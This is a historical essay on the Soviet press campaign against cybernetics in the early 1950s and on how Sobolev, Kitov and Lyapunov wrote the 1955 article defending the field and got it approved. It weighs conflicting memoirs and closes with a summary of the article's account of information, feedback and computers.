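# How Sergei Sobolev's 1955 article on cybernetics was written and published in the Soviet Union

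## Why did Soviet writers call cybernetics a pseudoscience?

The mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Alexey Lyapunov and the military computer specialist Anatoly Kitov published "The Main Features of Cybernetics" in the summer of 1955 in *Voprosy filosofii* ("Problems of Philosophy"), the leading Soviet philosophy journal. It was the Soviet scientific press's first favourable account of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. For the previous five years, Soviet writers had treated the field as an American fraud, and the same journal had published one of the fiercest attacks less than two years earlier.

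Cybernetics took its name from *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, a 1948 book by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wiener derived the word from the Greek for "steersman". The book's central idea is feedback, the return of information about a system's actual state to the device that controls it. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating up or down accordingly, and the human body keeps its own temperature steady in much the same way. Wiener argued that one theory could cover both cases, and he compared the brain with the new electronic computers. He also warned of a second industrial revolution, in which machines would take over routine mental work as steam engines had taken over physical work. Soviet critics aimed almost all of their attacks at these ideas.

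### The first attacks, 1950–1952

On 4 May 1950 Boris Agapov, who ran the science section of *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a newspaper for the intelligentsia, published an article there called "Mark III, a Calculator". It mostly mocked the American press. *Time* magazine had put a Harvard computer in military uniform on its cover, and Agapov took the uniform as proof of whom American science served. He laughed at the hope that a machine could follow thirty-eight branches of industry and forecast the next depression, and at a story, which he credited to Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, about a telephone exchange that fell ill from overwork. He described Wiener as "already old (although still brisk), very fleshy", and a smoker of cigars, in the translation given in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics* (Peters 2012). Agapov concluded that the purpose of all this nonsense was to prepare cannon fodder.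 The article never uses the word "cybernetics", as the historian Valery Shilov points out in *Рифы мифов* ("Reefs of Myths"), a study of the episode.

By then the Lenin Library, the Library of Foreign Literature and several institutes had already received copies of Wiener's book through official channels, and a few scientists who were allowed to buy abroad had their own. After Agapov's article, librarians moved the book into closed storage, where readers needed special permission to see it.

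Accounts differ on how thoroughly they did this. G. N. Povarov, an army officer and part-time graduate student at the time, said in a 1996 interview that the book went into closed storage because of Agapov's article. Some years later he wrote that the Lenin Library had acted on its own initiative, and that the Library of Foreign Literature had lent him the book freely in 1952 or 1953. Shilov does not believe the later version, because Glavlit, the censorship office, sent every library lists of titles to withdraw, and a librarian who improvised could get into trouble. But his argument is based on how the system was meant to work, and it doesn't quite disprove Povarov's memory of borrowing the book.

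Other recollections are less reliable. The engineer A. V. Shileiko remembered a Party-supervised seminar at SKB-245, a Moscow computer design bureau, where the staff studied Wiener and took a test on him. Shilov suspects that this happened in the late 1950s, several years later than Shileiko remembered. The philosopher Ernest Kolman gave two accounts of his own experience. In 1978 he wrote that a protest to an unnamed Central Committee secretary had got him personal access to the restricted books. In the 1982 account, the secretary is Pyotr Pospelov, and the letter led to the release of Wiener, Einstein and Bohr to everybody.

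People with clearance could read Wiener, as Kitov did in SKB-245's secret library, and some read him in home-made Russian translations. The mathematician Yuri Shreider remembered a garbled translation by an elderly pensioner at the bureau, which the bureau nevertheless kept strictly secret. Lev Kopelev, later a well-known dissident, translated the book with a fellow prisoner in the Marfino prison laboratory.

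Cybernetics first came under attack by name in 1951, and then only in passing. The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky contributed a chapter on "semantic idealism" to a volume against the "philosophical henchmen" of Anglo-American imperialism. Idealism, in Soviet usage, was the error of treating mind or ideas as more basic than matter, and the "semantic" kind was supposed to consist in reducing thought to operations with signs. The volume's main culprits were logicians and philosophers such as Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap. Yaroshevsky added cybernetics as a variety of the same thing and called its adherents "semanticist-cannibals". Peters connects the epithet with their recursive logic. Shilov, who cites the pages, has a simpler explanation: Yaroshevsky took Wiener's fear that many people would be unable to sell their labour and turned it into a demand to exterminate most of mankind. (Peters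 also assigns to this 1951 campaign a line about the mass delusion of ordinary people. It is Agapov's, from the year before.)

On 5 April 1952 Yaroshevsky devoted a whole article to cybernetics in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, "Cybernetics – a 'Science' of Obscurantists". He accused cyberneticists of equating vacuum tubes with nerve cells and the flow of electrons with thinking, as if a calculator needed only more tubes to become a mind. The machine had 18,800 tubes, while the brain had over ten billion cells. He answered that even the most advanced machine was simpler than a single-celled organism. Some of the article is bluster, but he also made a valid technical objection. American engineers had built a computer from two identical units that checked each other's results, and he pointed out that two units with the same design fault would agree on the same wrong answer. The Korean War was then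 in its second year, and he ended by saying that capitalists wanted robots at the conveyor belt because robots don't strike, and in bombers because a pilot might refuse to kill women working in rice fields.

Three more attacks followed that summer. Bernard Bykhovsky, a philosopher who specialised in criticising bourgeois philosophy, published "Cybernetics – an American Pseudoscience" in the popular science magazine *Priroda*. Kirill Gladkov, a science populariser, wrote "Cybernetics, or Longing for Mechanical Soldiers" for *Tekhnika – molodezhi*, a technology magazine for young people. Yu. Klemanov attacked the "cybernetics" of the brain in the medical workers' newspaper. In June 1953 Bykhovsky published another article, "The Science of Modern Slaveholders", in *Nauka i zhizn*. He wrote that ancient slaveholders had at least openly classed slaves as talking tools, while American "human engineering",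 which studied the worker as one component of an automatic system, did the same behind talk of democracy. Behaviourist psychologists, he argued, had reduced man to a talking animal, and cyberneticists now reduced him to a talking machine.

### The case made by "Materialist"

The best-known article of the series is "Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", which *Voprosy filosofii* published under the pseudonym "Materialist". It appeared in the fifth issue for 1953 (pages 210–219), after Stalin's death in March of that year, although some accounts date it to 1952. The author must also have finished it after Stalin died, because he refers to the April issue "for the current year" of the French Marxist journal *La Pensée*. Shilov identifies him as Viktor Kolbanovsky, a psychiatrist by training who had directed the Institute of Psychology in Moscow from 1932 to 1937. This fits Kolman's memoirs, in which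 he recalled first hearing of cybernetics on a Black Sea holiday in the summer of 1953, from Kolbanovsky, who was busy writing against it.

"Materialist" began with a point of Marxist doctrine rather than with Wiener. He argued that the economic system determines how technology develops, and that bourgeois sociologists who said technology drives history were excusing the capitalists by attributing wars and unemployment to machines, which nobody can blame. He then praised computers warmly. He wrote that they saved months of skilled work on bridges and tall buildings and that Soviet engineers used them too, and he was sure they made no mistakes. He objected to the Americans supplying their machines to the armed forces, and he listed the laboratories and their military customers from an article by the American computing writer Edmund Berkeley.

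He turned to the theory only after this. Wiener had defined cybernetics as the whole field of control and communication in machines and organisms, and "Materialist" concluded that its first task must be to prove that machines and organisms do not differ in principle. He quoted a London professor who considered the brain a giant computer with fifteen billion cells instead of 23,000 tubes. "Materialist" replied that the difference is one of quality, and that humans have designed every screw of a self-regulating machine, which acts only as they have set it to act.

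This was the charge of mechanicism, in Soviet usage the error of explaining life or thought as nothing more than machinery. The charge was awkward for Marxists because they honoured the eighteenth-century French materialist La Mettrie, who had written a book called *Man a Machine*. "Materialist" replied that La Mettrie had compared people to machines to oppose the belief that divine forces govern the body, which was progressive in its day. Cyberneticists, according to "Materialist", used the comparison to degrade people and to show that machines could replace the troublesome ones.

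"Materialist" based his own account of the brain on Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist of the conditioned reflex, whose work had official standing as the scientific basis of a materialist psychology. Pavlov had taught that only human beings have a "second signal system", speech, which lets them abstract and generalise. Wiener thought that a machine could show conditioned reflexes, and mentioned a device built by Grey Walter that responded to a whistle and steered round obstacles. "Materialist" rejected this, arguing that sound and light were only controlling a mechanism. He also cited an admission by a British philosopher, John Wisdom, that cybernetics left out the mental side of action, and remarked that the new science of the brain had overlooked consciousness.

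The last subject "Materialist" discussed was society. Wiener had written that once the second industrial revolution was complete, a person of average ability would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. "Materialist" asked who would then buy the goods, and argued that nobody could abolish the working class without abolishing capitalism. This would be a fair objection to someone who looked forward to that future, but Wiener was warning against it. "Materialist" presented the warning as a plan for production directed by a giant electronic brain, with no workers and therefore no strikes. "That is the god cybernetics serves!" he wrote, meaning war and the people who profit from it.

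"Materialist" accused cybernetics of both mechanicism, the view that thought is only machinery, and idealism, the view that mind comes before matter. These seem to be opposite mistakes, and he asserted the connection between them more than he argued for it. He described cybernetics as mechanicism turning into idealism, because it exaggerated one feature of things until that feature replaced the things themselves.

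A few months before, Bykhovsky had described how such a theory leads to idealism. The theorist first reduces the special laws of life and society to mechanical connections, then reduces those connections to formulas and equations. Only relations on paper are left, with nothing material in them, and this opens the way to idealism. A later critic, Teodor Gladkov, added two more routes. If machines are material and cannot think, a careless reasoner may conclude that thought is not a product of matter. And if organisms are like machines, he may conclude that somebody must have designed them. The reasoning is consistent if one accepts that each level of nature has its own laws, but none of these critics gave a reason to think that Wiener had reasoned in any of these three ways.

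### The dictionary and the last attack

The official definition appeared in the fourth edition of the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, edited by Mark Rozental and Pavel Yudin, which went to press on 27 March 1954. The unsigned entry defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" and a form of modern mechanicism that was highly compatible with idealism. It claimed that cybernetics was directed against dialectical materialism (the official Soviet philosophy), Pavlov's physiology and the Marxist understanding of society, and that warmongers were using it to recruit scientists for work on automatic weapons. The entry also presented cybernetics as a would-be universal science of nature, technology and society. The Soviet Union already had a doctrine with that scope, which helps explain why the entry called cybernetics a "pseudoscience" and not merely an "error".

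In a 2016 book on Soviet cybernetics, V. D. Pikhorovich cited sources who wished to stay anonymous as saying that the computer engineer E. A. Shkabara wrote the entry. She was deputy to Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet computer, and she reportedly offered him the entry to sign. Krushanov (2021), in *К истории кибернетики в СССР* ("On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR"), repeats the story with the caveat "if true", spelling her name Shkaraba, and suggests Lebedev's dislike of foreign fashions as a possible motive. Shilov rejects the story and says that Pikhorovich doesn't know the sources well. Nobody has produced a document or a named witness to support it, so it should not count as evidence of who wrote the entry.

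Teodor Gladkov, Kirill's son, published the last attack in the first issue for 1955 of Moscow University's journal, in the year he graduated in philosophy. Shilov guesses that Kirill or the security services supplied the material. Teodor went further into politics than anyone before him. He argued that if feedback were the one law of society, feudalism and capitalism would be mere stages of a single self-regulating organism, every worker would be a part with a fixed place, and a slump would be a technical fault. He also wrote that saying a computer thinks is like saying that a threshing machine creates the grain. But he distinguished cybernetic speculation from the general theory of self-regulating devices, which he said was developing fast, and the field's defenders could have accepted that distinction.

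Few of these critics had read Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the book they were condemning. Agapov relied on *Time* magazine. The historian Slava Gerovitch, in *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002), the standard history, traced the 1951 criticism to a single volume of an American journal of semantics and found that only "Materialist" quoted *Cybernetics* directly. The reprinted texts support this. "Materialist" gives the English title in full and quotes Wiener on the means of communication that hold a society together. In his footnotes for the cyberneticists, Teodor Gladkov cites two magazines, *Electronics* and *Wireless World*.

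Reading Wiener did not make "Materialist" much fairer. He copied out a passage in which Wiener doubts that the social sciences can ever supply reliable information and advises against expecting too much of them. "Materialist" took this as an attack on the laws of history, though it is better evidence that Wiener did not claim to have a full explanation of society.

### Who was behind the attacks?

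Gerovitch explains the attacks as a product of anti-American propaganda, without assuming any special hostility to cybernetics. The Party's propaganda department wanted more anti-American material, editors had to find topics, and a much-advertised American science was a convenient one. Each critic then went further than the last, from a joke about cigars to the charge that cybernetics fully embodied imperialist ideology. Peters similarly considers the attacks routine, anti-American in motive and much milder than those on genetics. He quotes the information theorist Ilia Novik's remark that cybernetics started out in the Soviet Union as "a normal pseudo-science".

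Shilov thinks somebody planned the attacks on cybernetics. He counts nine articles, several of which were prepared or published within weeks of each other. *Priroda* went to press on 25 June 1952 and *Tekhnika – molodezhi* on 20 July, and the medical newspaper printed its piece on 25 July. He reasons that because magazines were slow to publish, the writers must have submitted their texts at about the same time, on commission, rather than each reading Yaroshevsky and deciding to follow his example.

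This is suggestive, but the earliest of those dates is eleven weeks after Yaroshevsky's article, and Bykhovsky's piece in *Priroda* is only three pages long. A practised polemicist could have written it in that time. Shilov also treats the two attacks of 1953 as simultaneous, though one appeared in a June issue and the other in an autumn issue. He argues further that the authors were all ideologists who had either links to the security services or a past disgrace to live down. This argument has some force, but Kirill Gladkov signed as an engineer and Stalin Prize winner, and Shilov discounts this on the basis of one colleague's memoir. He cites no order from above, and a general demand for anti-American articles could have produced the same cluster of dates even if no one in the leadership had a view on Wiener.

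Krushanov doubts that there was a campaign. He argues that after Stalin died in 1953, while his heirs were fighting over power, a Party apparatus trained to wait for instructions would not have started a nationwide action by itself. He thinks it very probable that F. V. Konstantinov, who had taken over *Voprosy filosofii* in 1952, wanted to mark his arrival with something striking and found "Materialist" to write it. The argument about the Party apparatus works only for the attacks he discusses, those of 1953 and 1954, and five others had appeared while Stalin was alive. Konstantinov's supposed motive is also doubtful, because he had become editor in 1952 and the article did not appear until the autumn of 1953.

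Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin had a hand in the attacks on cybernetics, and can only speculate that he disliked it as he disliked other "imperialist" sciences. Yuri Zhdanov, who had headed the Party's science department, later recalled that Stalin never opposed cybernetics and did what he could to advance computing. This is one official's memory, but it is stronger than any evidence that Stalin opposed cybernetics.

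Hardly anyone disputes that Soviet scientists escaped real repression over cybernetics. Baranets and Verevkin (2018), in *Образ кибернетики в памяти отечественной науки* ("The Image of Cybernetics in the Memory of Russian Science"), hold that nobody suffered it. They also argue that publications against cybernetics were too rare to make a proper ideological campaign and were meant to stop a field from forming. Shilov agrees about the purpose of the publications and the absence of real repression. He observes that no cyberneticist was sent to the camps because nobody in the country yet called himself one.

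He does not accept that a small number of articles meant a small effect. Editors limited criticism of a foreign idea because too much might make readers curious. A participant in a 1950 medical debate explained that people treated an article as a directive unless it carried a note saying it was for discussion, and the dictionary entry had no such note.

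## Who wrote the 1955 article, and how was it approved?

Most of what is known about the article's origin comes from an interview Kitov gave to V. Neskoromny of the magazine *Kompyuterra* in November 1996, headlined "The Man Who Brought Cybernetics Out of the Secret Library". Kitov was seventy-six, and both of his co-authors were dead. Later writers follow this interview closely, sometimes word for word, so the few surviving papers from 1954 and 1955 are stronger evidence than the many retellings.

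### The draft

Kitov had served as an artillery officer throughout the war, studying university mathematics between battles. In 1945 he entered the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in Moscow as a second-year student, and he graduated in 1950 with a gold medal. He then worked for the Academy of Artillery Sciences and also represented the Ministry of Defence at SKB-245, where he had to inspect and accept the computers the bureau built for the armed forces. He had learned English as a student and could read Wiener in the original, though according to Shilov and Vladimir Kitov, Anatoly's son, he first needed written permission from Nikolai Voronov, the chief marshal of artillery.

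In the interview, Kitov dated his reading to 1952. G. A. Mironov, a programmer who worked under him, dates it to 1951 and says Kitov wrote the article that same year, but Mironov joined Kitov's staff only in July 1954 and cannot have witnessed either event. Both dates appear in a 2021 volume on Kitov's life and work, which Vladimir Kitov co-edited. In one chapter, he and Shilov place the appointment to SKB-245 in 1951, and two pages later in 1952. Kitov's own date is the better one to use, though he was recalling it more than forty years later.

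Kitov told Lyapunov about his enthusiasm for cybernetics. Lyapunov had taught him mathematics at the artillery academy and had since become a family friend. He agreed with Kitov and advised him to write an article explaining what cybernetics was. Peters adds that Lyapunov promised to co-author it, but in the interview Kitov mentioned only the advice. Kitov went back to the secret library and wrote the text there.

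According to Kitov, Lyapunov suggested involving Sobolev to help get the article printed. Kitov and Lyapunov visited Sobolev at his dacha in Zvenigorod, an hour west of Moscow. He studied the draft and agreed to sign it.

Sobolev's signature protected the article in a way that Kitov's and Lyapunov's could not. Kitov was a major in his early thirties, and Lyapunov, though a doctor of sciences, did not belong to the Academy of Sciences. Sobolev had become its youngest corresponding member in 1933, at twenty-five, and its youngest academician (full member) in 1939, at thirty. Peters also lists his Party membership from 1940 and his post from 1943 as deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy, where he contributed to the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. Critics had called cybernetics a tool of American warmongers, a charge that was awkward to make against the work of someone who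 had helped develop Soviet nuclear weapons.

He also had professional standing to speak about computers, as head of the department of computational mathematics at Moscow University, where Lyapunov first taught a course on programming in 1952–53.

### The editors and the Central Committee

Kitov and Lyapunov then went to *Voprosy filosofii*. Kitov recalled with some surprise that the editors hardly argued. They asked only that the authors get permission from the Party's Central Committee. At its offices on Staraya Square, some "sensible young fellows" in the science department heard them out and asked questions. The officials agreed that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but said this could not happen overnight and the authors should give several public lectures before the article came out. The lectures took a year, and the Central Committee then gave its consent.

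Dmitri Pospelov, a computer scientist who heard some of the early debates, explains the officials' request in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia* (1998), which he edited with Yakov Fet. He writes that senior Party officials in the 1950s never acted in their own name. They backed every directive with the opinion of "the broad masses" or of specialists, and a round of lectures would supply the specialists. This is a plausible description of how the Party worked, but it does not confirm Kitov's story, because Pospelov quotes the exchange with the editors in almost exactly the words of Kitov's interview. Peters's quotation of the officials' answer also comes from Kitov's side. Shilov and Vladimir Kitov say the authors went to the ideological department rather than the science department. None of these accounts cites a Party document, so the only evidence for the Central Committee's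 part is what Anatoly Kitov remembered.

Peters offers two guesses about why the editors were so accommodating. They may have expected the Party to refuse, so that they wouldn't have to, or they may have wanted a real debate. We can't tell which guess is right for the first visit, but there is good evidence of what the editors wanted by May 1955, when the board discussed the article with a stenographer present.

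### The lectures

The lectures are much better documented than the visits. One lecture that Lyapunov gave at the Academy's Energy Institute on 24 June 1954, "On the Use of Mathematical Machines for Logical Purposes", survives in transcript. His two examples were the control of lifts in a tall building and the proof of theorems in plane geometry, which no machine could yet do. He argued that in both cases the machine might appear to reason creatively, but the creative work belonged to the person who had written its program. Pospelov points out that Lyapunov returned to this argument several times.

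The discussion was friendly and ended in applause. A speaker called Taft thought little of broad generalisations, but Lyapunov replied that new sciences arise from them. Lyapunov also said that he had perhaps spent too much of his lecture arguing that cybernetics should not be dismissed and too little explaining what it contained, because he was still affected by the excessive attacks in the press.

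In the interview, Kitov said the response was positive everywhere, but Pospelov remembered Lyapunov speaking at Moscow University's seminar on machine mathematics in 1954, when philosophers and biologists objected so heatedly that the organisers had to call two long breaks. Lyapunov's side used the breaks to settle some of the objections in private.

In *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics* (2008), Vladimir Korolyuk recalls a meeting of the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954, when he was a graduate student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The meeting filled a hall in the university's main building. Kitov spoke first, in uniform, and moved from the practical uses of computers to the philosophy of cybernetics. Lyapunov then spoke about the links between computers and mathematical logic, and the mathematician M. R. Shura-Bura spoke about programming. Korolyuk felt that Kitov's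 talk had already settled the matter, and he asks who would have dared to contradict an officer speaking for the Soviet Army.

That settled the matter for that audience at most. The *Short Philosophical Dictionary* went to press with its attack on cybernetics that same March. More than a year later Lyapunov was still complaining that the Soviet abstracting journal for mathematics printed unfair remarks about Wiener in issue after issue, and that its editors ignored his protests.

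Korolyuk's date may also be wrong. Nikolai Vorontsov, who married Lyapunov's elder daughter, remembered a very similar meeting in the university's mathematics faculty in the spring of 1955. The hall was full and people expected an attack on cybernetics. Lyapunov opened, Kitov gave a clear, calm talk, and the opponents kept silent. Shilov and Vladimir Kitov quote both men and treat the meetings as separate. They may well have been, but the two men could also have remembered the same evening and dated it a year apart.

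One lecture that often appears in accounts of these events did not help get the article published. Shilov and Vladimir Kitov date a crowded lecture by Kitov at the House of Scientists in Leningrad to 27 December 1954. Their source is a letter to Lyapunov from P. I. Gulyaev, who was in the audience, but they date the letter to 30 December 1955. Gulyaev wrote as if the lecture had just taken place, and he mentioned that institutions were holding lectures on cybernetics and local newspapers were printing articles about it. This fits the end of 1955 much better than the end of 1954, and the article had been published months before then.

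The authors left their own record of the lectures in a note at the opening of the printed article. They wrote that they had taken into account the discussions of their talks at five places:

- the Energy Institute;
- the machine mathematics seminar of Moscow University's faculty of mechanics and mathematics;
- the university's biology faculty;
- the Steklov Mathematical Institute;
- the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computing Technology.

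Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov thanked eight people by name, including the logician Sofya Yanovskaya, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum, the animal behaviour researcher L. V. Krushinsky, and two of Kitov's fellow military specialists, I. A. Poletaev and M. G. Haase-Rapoport. *Základní rysy kybernetiky* (Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov, 1956), the Czech translation of the article, gives the same places and names.

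This acknowledgement is the best evidence for the lectures, because the authors published it at the time, where the people concerned could read it. It confirms that they tried out their ideas on mathematicians, engineers and biologists before publishing. It also supports Pospelov's recollection that Krushinsky read the text in advance and backed it without reservation. The authors did not mention the Moscow Mathematical Society, the Polytechnic Museum, the Institute of Philosophy or the Central Committee's own building, all of which appear in later lists. But because they were acknowledging discussions that had helped them, a missing name does not prove that a lecture never happened. They naturally gave no hint that the Party had asked for the lectures.

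Lyapunov also started a regular seminar on cybernetics at Moscow University in the 1954–55 academic year. Mathematicians, physiologists and linguists took part, and Pospelov calls it the first truly interdisciplinary seminar in Soviet science. It ran until Lyapunov's death in 1973 and met 141 times. Wikipedia's figure of 121 seminars in 1954–55 alone is hard to believe given that total, and nothing in Pospelov's history supports it.

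### When did all this happen?

Peters dates the visit to the editors to "sometime in 1952" and the lectures to 1953 and 1954. If he is right, the editors welcomed a defence of cybernetics and then, in the autumn of 1953, printed the attack on it by "Materialist". Peters recognises this difficulty, and partly to explain it, he suggests that the editors expected the Party to refuse.

A simpler explanation is that the visit took place later. In the interview, Kitov said he read Wiener in 1952 but gave no year for the visit. He said the lectures took one year, which, counting back from the summer of 1955, puts their start in 1954. Other accounts also point to a date after Stalin's death in March 1953. S. B. Ogandzhanyan and S. P. Prokhorov, two historians of computing, put the meeting with the Central Committee soon after his death and the first lectures in mid-1953. Pospelov says that winning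 support took about a year and a half and that the text reached the journal early in 1955, which gives a similar starting point. But he also describes the article as a reply to "Materialist", and in that case the authors cannot have offered it before the autumn of 1953. In a short memoir of Poletaev, Kitov dated the sharp struggle over cybernetics from 1954 onward.

Haase-Rapoport gave the latest date. He recalled that in the second half of 1954 the members of a seminar at a military research institute asked for talks on the "rational kernels" in cybernetics, and that he, Poletaev and Kitov agreed to give them. While preparing his talk, Kitov wrote a text that Lyapunov and Sobolev then read and that became the basis of the article. Haase-Rapoport's account is valuable because he took part and kept scientific diaries that fill dozens of large notebooks, but it does not fit Kitov's. If Kitov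 wrote the text only in late 1954, Lyapunov gave his June lecture before the article existed, and the officials cannot have made lectures a condition for printing it. Shilov and Vladimir Kitov quote Haase-Rapoport immediately after saying that Kitov began writing in 1952, and do not comment on the two-year gap.

Kitov may have written a first version in 1952 and rewritten it for the seminar, and Haase-Rapoport may have known only the second version. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it is a guess.

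The authors were still working on the text in 1955, so the printed article is not a draft from 1951 or 1952. They cite a 1953 Russian collection that contains Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a paper on entropy from the same year by the mathematician A. Ya. Khinchin, and an article on biophysics in the January 1955 issue of *Nauka i zhizn* by P. Gulyaev, probably the man who wrote from Leningrad. Nobody has produced an earlier version to compare with the printed one.

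### The board meeting of May 1955

The dates are firm from this point. The journal had page proofs by 14 May 1955, and the editorial board discussed them on 26 May. Semenov, a staff member, reminded the board that it had already seen the article once. He said the journal had needed something by specialists to correct the "inaccuracies" that the editors had allowed by treating cybernetics as a pseudoscience. M. I. Sidorov, the board's secretary, was pleased that the authors had cleared up the muddle in the earlier article without naming that article.

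Mark Rozental, the deputy editor, ran the discussion. He also co-edited the *Short Philosophical Dictionary*, which had condemned cybernetics about a year earlier, though nobody seems to have remarked on this. He proposed accepting the article and asked for changes where the authors compared machines with the brain. M. D. Kammari, by then the chief editor, found the text interesting and acceptable, but thought it likened machines to people too closely in places. Kolman, whose own article was to appear in the same issue, advised the authors to be more restrained about Wiener, because such people "waver" to one side or the other.

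Kitov and Lyapunov pushed back on some of the criticism. Kitov wanted to strengthen the passage on Wiener because he thought a bourgeois scientist who exposed capitalism was worth quoting. When the philosophers objected to calling part of a machine its "memory", Lyapunov told them that every student used the word and that a substitute would confuse readers, but he conceded that some of the phrasing was clumsy.

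At least one change can be traced. In the proofs, the authors cited Gulyaev for the claim that researchers had "experimentally" established that feedback processes in living organisms allow an "exact" mathematical description. Sidorov questioned the passage, and Kolman proposed limiting it to the "quantitative side" of these processes. The printed sentence omits "experimentally" and "exact" but does not include Kolman's phrase.

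### Who wrote it?

The order of the names is no help. The academician comes first, with his title, and the other two follow in alphabetical order.

Many contributors to the 2021 volume describe the article as Kitov's and say that he invited Lyapunov and Sobolev to join him. But many of these writers were his pupils and colleagues, his son helped to edit the book, and most of them add nothing to what Kitov said in 1996. Haase-Rapoport's account is stronger evidence that Kitov was the main author. He had no obvious reason to favour Kitov over Lyapunov, and he disagreed with Kitov about the date, which suggests that he was not repeating Kitov's story. He and Kitov both say that Kitov wrote the first draft and that Lyapunov and Sobolev saw it afterwards, and no account says that anyone else wrote it.

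Writers who put Lyapunov first are usually talking about something else. Peters reports that people later called him "the father of Soviet cybernetics", and Pospelov stresses his seminar and *Problemy kibernetiki* ("Problems of Cybernetics"), the series of volumes that he started in 1958. These are claims about who built up the field, and they are compatible with Kitov having written the draft. (In 1970 Lyapunov sent Kitov a telegram for his fiftieth birthday and called him the "first knight of cybernetics", a generous phrase that doesn't settle who wrote what.)

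There are signs, however, that Lyapunov did more than approve someone else's text. He was lecturing on the same problems by June 1954. Two of the people thanked in the opening note, S. V. Yablonsky and O. B. Lupanov, worked in the Academy's department of applied mathematics, where Lyapunov ran the programming section. At the board meeting he asked for the transcript so that the authors could finish the article, and the surviving copy comes from the archive of his daughter, N. A. Lyapunova. Kitov most probably wrote the first draft, and he and Lyapunov revised it together over many months. It is not known which of them wrote any particular passage.

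Even less is known about Sobolev's share. Peters says that nobody knows how much he contributed, and Ogandzhanyan and Prokhorov write only that he agreed to sign the article. The editors nevertheless treated it as his. At the board meeting, Semenov and Kolman both called it "Sobolev's article" in front of Kitov and Lyapunov. Kolman also mentioned that Sobolev had read and commented on Kolman's own article on cybernetics. This passing remark from 1955 shows that Sobolev was interested in the subject before either article appeared.

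Sobolev kept defending cybernetics in public through the late 1950s and wrote about it again with Lyapunov. A Czech journal of mathematics and physics published their paper in translation under the heading "Discussion", as Sobolev and Lyapunov (1959), *Kybernetika a přírodověda* ("Cybernetics and Natural Science"). If Sobolev had only lent his name to the 1955 article as a favour, he could have stopped once the danger was over. His later work makes it likely that he believed what he signed, but it is not evidence that he wrote any of it.

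## What did the article say, and how did it answer the attacks?

Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov defined cybernetics as a new scientific direction, a body of theories, hypotheses and points of view about control and communication in automatic machines and living organisms. They admitted that it was not yet a coherent discipline, and they divided it into three parts:

- information theory, mainly the statistical theory of processing and transmitting messages;
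- the theory of fast electronic computing machines, as a theory of "self-organising logical processes" similar to human thinking;
- the theory of automatic control, mainly the theory of feedback, including the study of the nervous system and sense organs "from a functional point of view".

Pospelov and Fet reprint the Russian text in full. Flores's English translation in *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022) is reliable on the argument but less so on technical details. For example, one passage in the original is about the *law* by which a controlling device converts information, but the translation has "the replacement of the information conversion".

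### Information and its measure

The article gave the word "information" a very wide meaning, which covered the effect of the surroundings on an animal, what a person learns by studying, messages on a telephone line and the numbers inside a computer. In every case the message that arrives is one of a definite number that could have arrived. The energy spent on sending it has little to do with its effect, since a telephone call can stop a factory, summon the fire brigade or wish somebody a happy holiday. The article compared the concept of information with that of energy, which had let physicists look at all of nature from one point of view and had ruled out perpetual motion machines.

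The article measured the amount of information in one of *n* equally likely messages as *I* = log *n*. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. (The journal printed "bit" as "bid", and the Czech translation copied the mistake.) A message chosen from eight equally likely messages carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers can identify it. The article used a logarithm so that the measure would grow in proportion to the amount of equipment. Ten two-position relays can store ten bits, and twenty can store twenty.

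Messages are usually not equally likely, and for that case the authors took over Claude Shannon's formula for entropy, the uncertainty that a message removes:

*H* = −(*P*₁ log *P*₁ + *P*₂ log *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ log *P*ₙ)

Suppose a device can send four signals, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits. Four equally likely signals would give 2 bits. The first device's signals carry slightly less information on average because the user can guess that the most common one will come next.

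The article listed three properties of *H*: it changes continuously with the probabilities, it is zero only when the outcome is certain, and it is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. It also noted that the entropies of independent events add up. It then wrongly claimed that no other formula has the three properties. Minus the logarithm of the sum of the squared probabilities has all three, and it also adds up for independent events. Proving that the formula is unique requires a stronger addition rule that also covers events that depend on one another. The Czech translator changed "three" to "four", which doesn't repair the claim. The mistake is surprising because two professional mathematicians signed the article, though they were writing for philosophers and may not have cared much.

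### Control loops, computers and nerve cells

Sobolev and his coauthors described control as the use of small masses and small amounts of energy, which carry information, to direct much larger ones. Every automatically controlled system has two parts, a regulator and the object it controls. The regulator sends control signals to the object and receives feedback from it. In the simplest case, the feedback shows how far the object has strayed from the required position, and the regulator makes a correction proportional to this error. The most complicated case is the nervous system. The brain sends impulses to the muscles and receives feedback about the limbs' actual position from the eyes, the other senses and the muscles themselves. Other feedback loops inside the body regulate temperature, blood pressure and chemical composition.

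The article then explained how a computer works, which few readers of a philosophy journal in 1955 would have known. A programmer breaks a problem down into elementary operations and codes each command as a number. The machine can choose its next step according to its results so far. Because it stores its commands in the same memory as its data, it can also calculate with the commands and alter its own program, which is what the article meant by a "self-organising" process.

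They reduced all this to choices between two values. In binary notation 25 is 11001, and finding each digit of a result means working out a function that can only equal 0 or 1. Two operations are enough to build any such function: multiplication, and an addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. Engineers can therefore assemble a logical machine from two simple kinds of circuit, made of relays that are either on or off. (The authors added that an addition with 1 + 1 = 1 would do equally well. It would not, because "and" and "or" alone can't produce "not".)

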